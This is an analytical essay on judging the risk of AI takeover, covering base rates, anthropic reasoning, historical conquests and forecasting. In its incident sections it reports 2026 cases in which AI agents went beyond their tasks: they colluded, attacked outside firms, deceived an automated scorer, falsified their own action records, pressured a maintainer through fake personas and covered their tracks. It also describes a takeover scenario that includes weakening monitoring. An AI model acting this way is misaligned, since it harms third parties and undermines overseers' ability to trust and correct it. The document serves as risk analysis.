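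After ten trials, the highest estimate is nine times the lowest, and the sceptic has hardly changed her mind. By 100 trials the highest is only about twice the lowest. With a short record, people's estimates mostly reflect the assumptions they began with. Ten trials also don't rule out much, since an event with a 25 percent chance of happening in each trial still has a more than 5 percent chance of never happening in ten.

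None of these estimates reaches zero, and a small chance per trial can become a large one over many trials. A record without the event is therefore reassuring only about periods much shorter than the record itself. If each trial is a year and 100 years have passed without the event, Laplace's rule gives about a 1 percent chance that it happens in the next year and about a 50 percent chance that it happens at least once in the next 100 years. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the 100-year chance is about 29 percent.

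### What counts as a trial

The formulas assume that the event could have happened in each trial. Suppose engineers finished a dam above the village last year. The 300 dry years are still good evidence about the river, but almost no evidence about whether the dam will burst, because there was no dam for 299 of them.

Nearly all the years without an AI takeover are like the years before the dam. No machine in 1750 or 1950 could have seized control of the world, so those years would have passed without a takeover whether or not very capable AI is dangerous, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If today's systems can't do it either, as the International AI Safety Report found, then n is 0 and the prior doesn't change.

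With no trials (n = 0), Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50 percent. That figure is an assumption built into the formula, so it isn't evidence that takeover has a 50 percent chance. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent for other reasons can keep that estimate, but she can't cite the absence of past takeovers to support it. Nor does the record support confidence that we will stay in control. No system has yet been better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, so there are no cases of people keeping control of one.

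Past years do count as trials of a different event, somebody building such a system. Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s without building one, which is some evidence against anyone completing step 1 of the takeover argument next year. But the years are not alike, since developers now have far more computing power than in 1960.

Weaker AI systems can serve as partial trials of takeover. The weight of each trial depends on how likely the system was to do something alarming if very capable systems are dangerous. Suppose that chance is 10 percent, and that a weaker system would never do anything alarming if very capable systems are safe. Each system that behaves well then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9. Ten independent systems that behave well multiply the odds by about 0.35, which lowers a 50 percent probability of danger to 26 percent. If the ten were copies of one model, they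 would amount to little more than a single trial, and the probability would fall only to about 47 percent.

Whether 10 percent is realistic depends on whether developers trained the system in much the same way as its more capable successors. If they didn't, its behavior will be weak evidence about theirs. It also depends on whether the system has an opportunity, such as access to computers outside the company, and something to gain by using that opportunity, and on whether people could notice if it did so.

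Even then, a weak system may behave well because it is weak. If its aims conflict with its developers' and it can tell that it would lose a fight, it does better by cooperating for now. Similarly, a bank clerk who has never taken £50 from the till might still steal from an unlocked vault. In such a case we would expect good behaviour whether or not the danger is real, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. But this explanation works only for systems that can plan that far ahead. A chatbot that cannot keep a secret for the length of a conversation is not hiding its aims until it is stronger, so its good behaviour is better evidence about those aims, though its successors may have different ones.

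### A record that limits natural risks

Humanity's survival so far puts a limit on how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. Asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases could have wiped out humanity in any year of its history, so each year of survival is evidence about that risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to calculate that limit for all natural causes, including those nobody has thought of.

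If the annual extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, that chance would have been one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that as well. If the count starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the annual risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

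Other evidence fits these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years, and fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates are also below the limit. Of the natural catastrophes that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked, only one may come close to the limit of once in 14,000 years. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, but most of them are probably not deadly enough to end the species. The largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

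These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen since prehistory. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same method and the same one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 2.8 percent, a limit roughly 2,500 times looser than 1 in 87,000. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. From his estimate, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes. AI systems able to take over do not yet exist, so there is no survival record from which the method could set a limit on their risk.

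An old record can still be useful after conditions change, if someone can estimate how much they changed. For example, if natural diseases now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tightest limit is right. An epidemiologist could investigate whether air travel has had anything like that effect. The same approach doesn't work for AI takeover, because there was never a natural risk of it for modern conditions to multiply.

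### Observation selection effects

Humanity's survival might also be misleading because nobody could have recorded its extinction. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with the asteroid that hit Earth about 65 million years ago. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the mass extinction that led to humans, so any human geologist will find such an impact in the past, even if such impacts are extremely rare.

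*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that scientists who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that leave nobody to look back on them. In one of the paper's examples, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption in a given period, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. An eruption has therefore occurred on 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or one in eleven. The true chance of an eruption is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

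Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had gone further in 2005, arguing that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival cannot rule out even catastrophes that sterilise a typical region of space every 1,000 years. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they proposed a limit on the frequency of such catastrophes that avoids this problem by using the date of Earth's formation. If the catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late.

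If they are right, a believer in takeover can answer the no-precedent objection, at least for takeovers that kill everyone, by pointing out that such a takeover would leave nobody to observe it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes the most thorough case against this reasoning. He accepts the figure of 5.5 but points out that survival is itself evidence about the eruption rate. Suppose the inhabitants of one planet look back over eleven periods and find a single eruption, which they survived. If the chance of an eruption is 50 percent per period, the probability of that history is about 0.05 percent, because nearly all such planets would have lost their inhabitants by then. If the chance is one in eleven, the probability is about 3.9 percent, which makes the history 72 times more likely under the lower rate. Survivors have usually seen fewer eruptions than the real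 rate would predict, but a long survival also suggests that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth and whose existence does not depend on what happens here. She would take Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human geologist with the same data has the same evidence about eruptions and should therefore reach the same conclusion, even though he could never have observed Earth failing to survive. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar Bayesian argument. Thomas acknowledges, however, that a full analysis depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers still dispute.

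The anthropic shadow may not matter much even if it is real. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for it, and in their simplest model their upper limits on natural extinction risk changed by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so quickly, so our long history is evidence against a very high risk. The correction becomes large only if science was almost certain to take about 200,000 years to develop. They find that implausible because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

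The anthropic shadow, the selection effect that hides past catastrophes that would have left no observers, is mostly irrelevant to AI takeover. Survivors of a takeover could notice it, so the effect can't explain why we haven't seen one that left survivors. It could hide a takeover that killed everyone, but no system has ever been capable of that. The objection that takeover has never happened can be answered without the anthropic shadow, because there have been no trials.

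### Assessing an unprecedented risk by theory

When there is no record of an event, scientists can sometimes estimate its risk by working out what would cause it. Laplace knew that his rule of succession was a poor substitute for this. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood why it rises would be far more confident.

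During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion, until the fire had spread around the world. No earlier explosion had done this, but none had been atomic, so they gave no evidence about whether an atomic bomb would.

Emil Konopinski and his colleagues instead compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy, mainly as radiation from its electrons. The reaction could sustain itself only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a pessimistically high value, and they made similarly pessimistic assumptions about other unknowns. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed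 at extreme temperatures, but none of the bombs then under consideration could have made enough air that hot.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers this analysis fairly definitive but notes that it contains no estimate of the probability of disaster. Konopinski's report called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental foundations. Hours before the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

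In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone might have calculated such a figure. When he asked the physicist Hans Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

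A theoretical assessment can be wrong if the theory is wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Konopinski's team was less vulnerable to such mistakes because it left a margin for error and chose pessimistic values.

Some new technologies produce events that have already happened many times in nature. Around 2000, some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From the Moon's survival, one group calculated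 upper limits on the risk from ten years of experiments. The limits ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on assumptions such as how fast the strangelets would be moving.

Kent disputed that such limits were reassuring on their own. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone means 60,000 expected deaths. But he also stressed that an upper limit is not an estimate, and that the real risk could be far smaller or zero. The physicists had separate theoretical reasons for thinking that killer strangelets do not exist.

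Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hit Earth, but researchers have a theory of asteroid impacts and have observed thousands of small ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains that researchers work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, extend that pattern to impacts larger than any yet observed, and estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

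According to figures that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide hit Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those at least 5 kilometres wide about once in 6 million years, which is a chance of about 1 in 60,000 per century. Astronomers can improve on these averages by tracking individual asteroids. They have found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids that are at least a kilometre wide, and none of those is on course to hit us in the next hundred years.

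### Whether AI has a comparable theory

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing like this exists for AI, whose dangers depend on technological progress and governance rather than on a purely physical system. They are right about what is known now, but some researchers are trying to change that.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes estimating the "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI system will escape human control. Researchers would measure how often overseers succeed against more capable systems and how that rate changes as the gap in ability grows, then extrapolate to systems that do not exist yet. This resembles the method for asteroids. The paper acknowledges that the tests would have to be more realistic before the result could serve as an estimate. It also points out that the risk accumulates each time people deploy such a system. The paper gives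 Compton's own figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the one in Kent's account, perhaps because nobody calculated the number.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses equations to model a race between AI capabilities and people's ability to oversee them. In one example, diverting enough research effort away from capabilities prevents runaway growth, but oversight still does not keep pace. The outcome depends on how much extra labour speeds up oversight research and how quickly that research gets harder. Nobody has good measurements of either. The paper also measures the adequacy of oversight by dividing its level by the level of capabilities, which it calls "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". Konopinski's team had unknown quantities too, but they could use physics to set plausible upper limits on them.

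Extrapolating from minor AI failures to a takeover is also much less reliable than extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones, because large and small asteroids obey the same laws. Developers change their AI systems after a failure, which may prevent the next one, and a more capable system may fail in ways that weaker ones never did. AI systems may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

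Step 3 of the takeover argument is a kind of theory, since it explains why systems with very different aims might all seek power. But it is only about as informative as knowing that nitrogen releases energy when it fuses. To rule out a burning atmosphere, Konopinski's team also had to work out how quickly that energy would escape. Similarly, for AI, someone would have to work out whether training, oversight and the risks of defying people outweigh the advantages of gaining power, and nobody knows how to put these on a common scale. If someone copied the physicists' method and chose the most dangerous plausible assumption for every unknown, all five steps of the argument would hold. That would not make takeover likely, but it does mean that nobody can yet rule it out the way the physicists ruled out a burning atmosphere.

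## Partial precedents: small conquering forces and unauthorised AI agents

One reply to the no-precedent objection is that, although an AI takeover has never happened, most of its parts have. Small groups have conquered large societies, and in 2026 AI agents broke into organisations' computers without permission.

Reasoning from partial precedents often works. Before July 1969 nobody had walked on the Moon, but rockets had reached orbit, astronauts had worked outside their spacecraft, and a crew had flown around the Moon and come home. It would have been unwise to bet against a landing just because it was unprecedented. The reasoning works less well when the part without a precedent is the hard one. Clinics routinely thaw frozen embryos, and a few companies have stored frozen human bodies for decades, but nobody has revived one of the bodies. How much the cases support the takeover argument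 therefore depends on which of its five steps they cover and how hard the others are.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, made the historical case in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which AI Impacts published in 2020. He was answering people who thought a single entity could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined.

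Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire and its several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000, and ruled through him for a time. In 1520 the inhabitants rose up and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city.

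Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and then gave orders through him. The Spanish needed another forty years to put down the last resistance. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand soldiers, set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He took several, sometimes from opponents who had more cannons than he did.

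Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders also had the advantage of experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century taking ports around Africa, so they were good at judging whom to threaten, whom to befriend and when they could safely break their word. They succeeded despite knowing little about the places they invaded and fighting one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might not need godlike technology or vast resources to take over if it had a similar advantage in strategy and diplomacy.

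One objection is that these forces were not really small. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 99 percent of the attackers were local people with their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. Kokotajlo treats this as part of his argument. He suggests picturing a war between people and other people with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up in charge of the winning side. But Cortés could not have won if the unpopular empire's enemies had refused to join him. An AI system that depends on human helpers would have the same weakness, at least until it could do without them.

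The longest dispute is about disease. Matthew Barnett argued in the comments that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. By some estimates, diseases from Europe and Africa eventually killed 90 to 95 percent of the native population of the Americas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed their emperor and his heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

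Kokotajlo replied that no plague helped Afonso, and that an epidemic which killed nine people in ten would still have left Pizarro hopelessly outnumbered. The conquest would then show that a force can defeat a society 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett answered that an army may not function at all when most of its commanders are dead and the survivors are sick or nursing relatives. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusions held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books, without explaining what in them had changed his mind. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he now knew a lot more about the subject and his overall opinion was the same.

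Cortés's campaign provides a rough test of the two views. He gained control of Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, which supports Kokotajlo, but lost it again within a year. His lasting victory came after the epidemic, when he also had far more allies, so we can't tell whether the epidemic or the allies made the difference. Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, but he took ports, not whole empires, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea. Both conquests of whole societies involved epidemics.

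The conquerors also had human motives. They crossed an ocean for gold, land and rank, and they already understood that power was useful. Their success is evidence about whether a small party that wants power can win it (step 4), but not about whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours and seek power to achieve them (steps 2 and 3).

Even for step 4, three successes cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo denies that he picked them selectively, partly because he knows of few failures among the conquistadors. But Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated in 1520, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. The conquests do show, contrary to the view Kokotajlo set out to answer, that a party can start with a tiny fraction of its opponents' resources and still win, though it seems to need allies, luck or both.

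### Miller's wider collection

The economist James Miller collected many more cases in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay he wrote with extensive help from AI. It describes thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and gives historical parallels for each. The parallels for seizing power include the Norman knights, the Bolsheviks, rabbits in Australia and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while sending false readings to the people monitoring them.

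Miller's collection covers more of the takeover argument than Kokotajlo's. For step 3, he points out that revolutionaries with very different ideals, in France, Russia, Cuba and Iran, all sought control of the police, the newspapers and the courts. For step 5, he describes how a Chinese general let Manchu forces through the Great Wall in 1644 to help him against rebels. The Manchus took the throne and ruled until 1912. He also cites Sam Altman. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 90 percent of the staff threatened to resign.

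Several of these parallels are weak. People wrote Stuxnet and chose its target, so it is an example of software doing what its makers wanted. Altman returned because employees and investors wanted him back, which shows that a board can lose to other people.

Miller has a better case in the British East India Company, which he calls a natural template for AI systems that people introduce to manage trade or finance. The Company began as a trading firm. After defeating the ruler of Bengal in 1757, it acquired the right to collect taxes there and built up an army larger than most kings had. There was no single coup that its opponents could have prevented. The Company fits step 3 well because its owners wanted profit, and taxes and soldiers turned out to be good ways of getting it.

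But the Company gradually lost its power to the British state. Parliament attached conditions to a loan the Company needed in 1773, and in 1784 it put a government board in charge of the Company's political decisions. In 1858, after a great rebellion in India, the Crown took over the Company's territories. The British state thus corrected the organisation it had licensed, but this took 85 years. The Indians whom the Company governed had no power to correct it, and the Crown's takeover only replaced one foreign ruler with another.

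Miller compares humanity to the Indians, but people would also be in Parliament's position, since they build AI systems and decide what the systems may do. Parliament could restrain the Company because it had courts, a navy and an income that the Company did not control. If the analogy holds, people could correct an AI system that had outgrown its purpose only as long as they kept some comparable power outside the system's control. Step 5 concerns whether they would keep that power, and the Company's history can't settle that question.

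### The intrusion at Hugging Face

These conquerors were all human. The best evidence about machines comes from AI systems that are too weak to take over but can serve as partial trials. Some of those trials went badly in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each AI agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the open internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another research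 organisation.

Most of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaws. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had got each flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation* (2026), calls the attack on Hugging Face an offshoot of that effort. The agents apparently hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked.

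The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had. OpenAI notes that the operation did not improve their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and most of those took part anyway. One called the attack malicious and refused. A commenter on the forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

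The agents also cooperated more than the investigators expected. Some took charge of assigning work to others, and some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the falsifications they found were small tests, which the agents said were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.

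These findings warrant caution. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report, although they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

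The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so the 700 attackers should be counted as something much closer to one independent trial than to 700.

### Other unauthorised actions

A second case makes it less likely that the first was only a fault in one model's training. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a computer-security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

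In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing the problem and found no evidence of harm to anyone.

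Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent incidents. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and had switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the agents did not escape from anything. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents explicitly what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

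At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta made a similar admission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. The behaviour is not limited to one developer. But nearly all the serious cases happened during tests in which developers or evaluators had asked agents to hack something, often with safeguards turned off, so they do not show how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

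### A warning shot or a test gone wrong

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It takes the attack as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls, work together without permission and do dangerous things nobody told them to do.

Others interpret these incidents as more ordinary behaviour. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent pursuing a test far beyond what researchers intended. A reader commenting on Cotra in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* doubted that "rogue agency" was the right term and suggested the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. AISI says much the same about its own case.

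These readings conflict less than they seem to. According to step 3 of the takeover argument, a system with an ordinary goal will collect access, information and helpers because they are useful. The agents did roughly this to pass a test. "They were only trying to pass" is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agents had turned against humanity, but it does not count against step 3.

The agents' motive does matter for what they would have done next. An agent that wants to pass a test has little use for Hugging Face's servers once the test is over, whereas Cortés wanted to keep Mexico. Some signs suggest that the agents' aims had spread beyond their own tasks. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its exercise into work for the "swarm", and others helped when they had nothing to gain. OpenAI suspects this came from having rewarded agents in training for working together. If so, the agents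 were applying a habit in the wrong place, which is still misalignment but far from a plan to rule anyone.

A third reading is that the operators were mainly at fault. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from Recorded Future, a company that sells security services, argues that the greater concern is how poorly they monitored the agents. This argument has considerable merit. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not realise what it meant. Bad monitoring explains why the agents got so far, but it doesn't explain why they tried.

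Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators also wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe of AISI, which sells no models and was reporting a failure in its own laboratory. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted involvement.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes much further than OpenAI. Speaking for herself, she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring meant to detect it and gradually gain control of the company's research. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems.

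Her percentage is hard to interpret because nobody knows the total distance, and the remaining part may be much harder than the part already covered. Cotra was measuring how far the agents' inclinations had moved, in areas such as cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and she concedes that they made little effort to be stealthy or pursue a long-term strategy. July's events provide little evidence on the separate question of whether agents could keep control of a company whose staff can shut off the computers.

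### Matching the cases to the five steps

The table gives the nearest observed case for each step of the takeover argument.

| Step | Nearest case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very capable, goal-directed systems | Agents that pursued hacking tasks for days | Ability beyond that of people in most fields |
| 2. Aims that conflict with human wishes | Agents that attacked outsiders while noting that this was out of bounds | Aims that last beyond a task |
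| 3. Seeking power | Agents that collected passwords and access; the East India Company's taxes and army | Any sign of AI seeking power over society |
| 4. Winning it | The Spanish conquests; for AI, a few days inside another company's systems | Any AI system that has won lasting power, or any conqueror of all humanity |
| 5. People cannot correct the system | Peoples under colonial rule | Any AI case |

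Steps 4 and 5 have no real precedent involving AI. The human cases are partial precedents, but they involve people who already had lasting ambitions, which the AI agents seem to have lacked. Nobody has observed a single party that combines lasting ambition like Cortés's with the speed and numbers of the July agents.

The agents' resources grew for a while. They gained passwords, computing power and, between 13 and 19 July, administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. But they had no money or hardware of their own. At around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack faded.

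Their projects also outlasted individual agents. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to another with the same task and more time left. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board only days before, and the agent that built the new one seems not to have known about any other board. This looks more like the same training producing the same behaviour twice than like one plan surviving an attempt to stop it. That is little reassurance to a developer, because deleting the messages does not change the training.

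The agents mostly did not resist correction. When Hugging Face locked them out, some noted that their passwords no longer worked, told the others and waited. The agent that covered its tracks in AISI's test came closer to resisting, but it was evading a stranger's objection and did not try to stop AISI from ending the run. People had no trouble stopping the agents once they understood what was happening, but OpenAI did not understand until 20 July, about twelve days after the messages began.

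### How far the incidents should move a sceptic and a believer

AI agents have attacked targets without being told to, so sceptics who thought this would never happen were wrong. Unlike the blackmail in fictional office scenarios, these attacks had real targets, so sceptics can't dismiss them as fiction.

Many sceptics have different doubts, however. Someone who always expected AI systems to cheat and break rules, but thinks people will be able to stop them, has now seen people do so. She should still become somewhat less confident that people can stop them, mainly because it took so long for anyone to notice. Her estimate of the chance of takeover should rise, perhaps noticeably in relative terms, but if it was very low in June it should still be low now.

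Someone who already believed the takeover argument should hardly change her mind, because she expected something like this. The incident might even reassure her on one point, since it is some evidence that these particular models were not hiding hostile aims until they were strong enough to win, although their successors might. Agents with that plan would have had good reason not to leave behind more than 70,000 messages and files and draw the attention of every AI company and several governments.

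Sceptics would have reason to change their views much more if agents kept going after their task had ended, copied themselves to computers outside their developers' control, or resisted an attempt to shut them down. But Cotra points out that agents able to do these things might also be better at hiding them.

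## Choosing a reference class for AI takeover

A sceptic and a believer who read about the July attacks would have started from very different estimates of the chance of takeover. One way to choose a starting estimate is to take the outside view, which means finding past cases that resemble AI takeover and checking how often they ended badly. This method has a good record on building projects, and the reasons it works there show what it would need to work for AI.

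### Forecasting from past projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team of academics and teachers who were writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each of them wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said that about 40 percent had given up, and that the ones he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly weaker than average. The team carried on and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

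Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, uses this story to introduce reference-class forecasting, which turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough to provide statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find out how the results of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, and adjust the forecast only if there is evidence that the project differs from the rest.

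Planners badly need a procedure like this. Adjusted for inflation, railways cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If poor data had caused the errors, some forecasts would have been too high and others too low, and the errors would have shrunk as the data improved. Flyvbjerg concludes that planners were too optimistic or, when competing for public money, dishonest.

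In 2004 the British government began to require the method for large transport projects. The class for roads contained 172 completed projects, and 80 percent had gone over budget by no more than 32 percent. A planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32 percent to the estimated cost of a road, and a planner who accepts a 50 percent chance adds 15 percent. For railways the additions are 57 and 40 percent. Consultants soon applied these figures to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for surprises, but the consultants calculated that an 80 percent chance of staying within budget would require a budget of £400 million. The tram that opened in 2014 covered only part of the planned network and cost £776 million.

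According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, planners in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland have also used the method. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with the most common alternatives on data from real projects and found that it predicted both cost and time best. However, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a study of how one budget came about, argues that bias in cost estimates is unavoidable and that trying to remove it is futile. A single budget is weak evidence against the method, because the method is meant to improve accuracy on average.

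Two of the limits that Flyvbjerg acknowledges matter a great deal for AI. Past cases may not show that a more extreme outcome is possible, and the right class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Even for ordinary projects, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as "both art and science".

### One event, many classes

Choosing a reference class is hard because every event belongs to many classes, and their rates often differ. The logician John Venn pointed this out in the nineteenth century. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014), a blog post that quotes him, also gives an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which we want to know the probability that a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis will die within a year. Suppose that 0.5 percent of forty-year-old men die within a year, and 15 percent of people with tuberculosis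 do. The man belongs to both groups, and to many others.

Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which here would be forty-year-old men with tuberculosis. His followers hold that if nobody has kept those statistics, the two broader figures support no conclusion. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that we can often draw a reasonable conclusion even then.

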